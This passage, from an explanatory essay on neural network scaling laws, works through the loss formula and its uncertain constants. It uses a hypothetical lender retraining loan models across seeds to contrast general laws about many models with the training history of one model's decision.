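N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The estimated values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

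For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct next token. Doubling the data lowers the loss by about 0.03. The formula's constants are less certain than its general shape. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the original data and estimated β at about 0.37.

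Scaling laws, like Kepler's laws, fit the observations without explaining them. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents from the data and the network's design. Competing explanations attribute the exponents to the structure of the data, the skills a task requires, or the way networks store features.

Even a perfect scaling law would leave most questions about a single output unanswered, because it predicts only the average loss. The same average improvement of 0.03 nats per token could come from every token becoming slightly more predictable, or from one token in a hundred becoming about 20 times as probable while the rest stayed the same.

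A scaling law also can't explain why two models of the same size, trained on the same data, treat one applicant differently, because N and D are the same for both. McCoy's 100 models would seem to confirm a law about ordinary accuracy almost perfectly, yet some of them got every swapped sentence wrong.

### Laws for many models and histories of one

A law about many models and the history of one model usually explain different things. Suppose a lender trains 100 loan models that differ only in their random seeds, and all 100 refuse applicant B. The details of any one run then add little to the explanation, because another run would have refused her too. The lender should look for the cause in what the runs share, such as the data and the training method.

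Now suppose that 70 of the models refuse B. The lender removes one loan officer's past decisions from the file, retrains with the same 100 seeds, and finds that 40 models refuse her. The officer's decisions raised the proportion of refusals from 40% to 70%, which is a general fact about models trained this way. But only one model decided B's case. At least 30 of the 70 refusals must have become approvals, and as many as 60 could have, if the 30 models that had approved her switched to refusing. So if the lender knows only these totals, the chance that the officer's decisions made the difference for B could be from 43% to 86%. To find out whether they did, the lender has to retrain the model that refused her with the same seed, leaving out the officer's decisions and changing nothing else.

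The two kinds of explanation also depend on each other. Chen and colleagues followed how individual networks developed and found the same sequence with every seed, which makes the sequence a small general law. Anyone who says that removing certain data would have changed B's result is relying on general knowledge of how training works, or on an experiment.

The two kinds of explanation do compete when someone uses one to answer a question that needs the other. "Models trained on this much data are wrong 8% of the time" doesn't explain an error about B, and the history of one training run doesn't show that another run would have gone the same way. A lender whose model trains in a few minutes can check both kinds of explanation, but checking them for a language model takes much more computing. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models generalise grammar, the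 retraining needed to validate the attributions took about 5,700 hours of computing on graphics processors.
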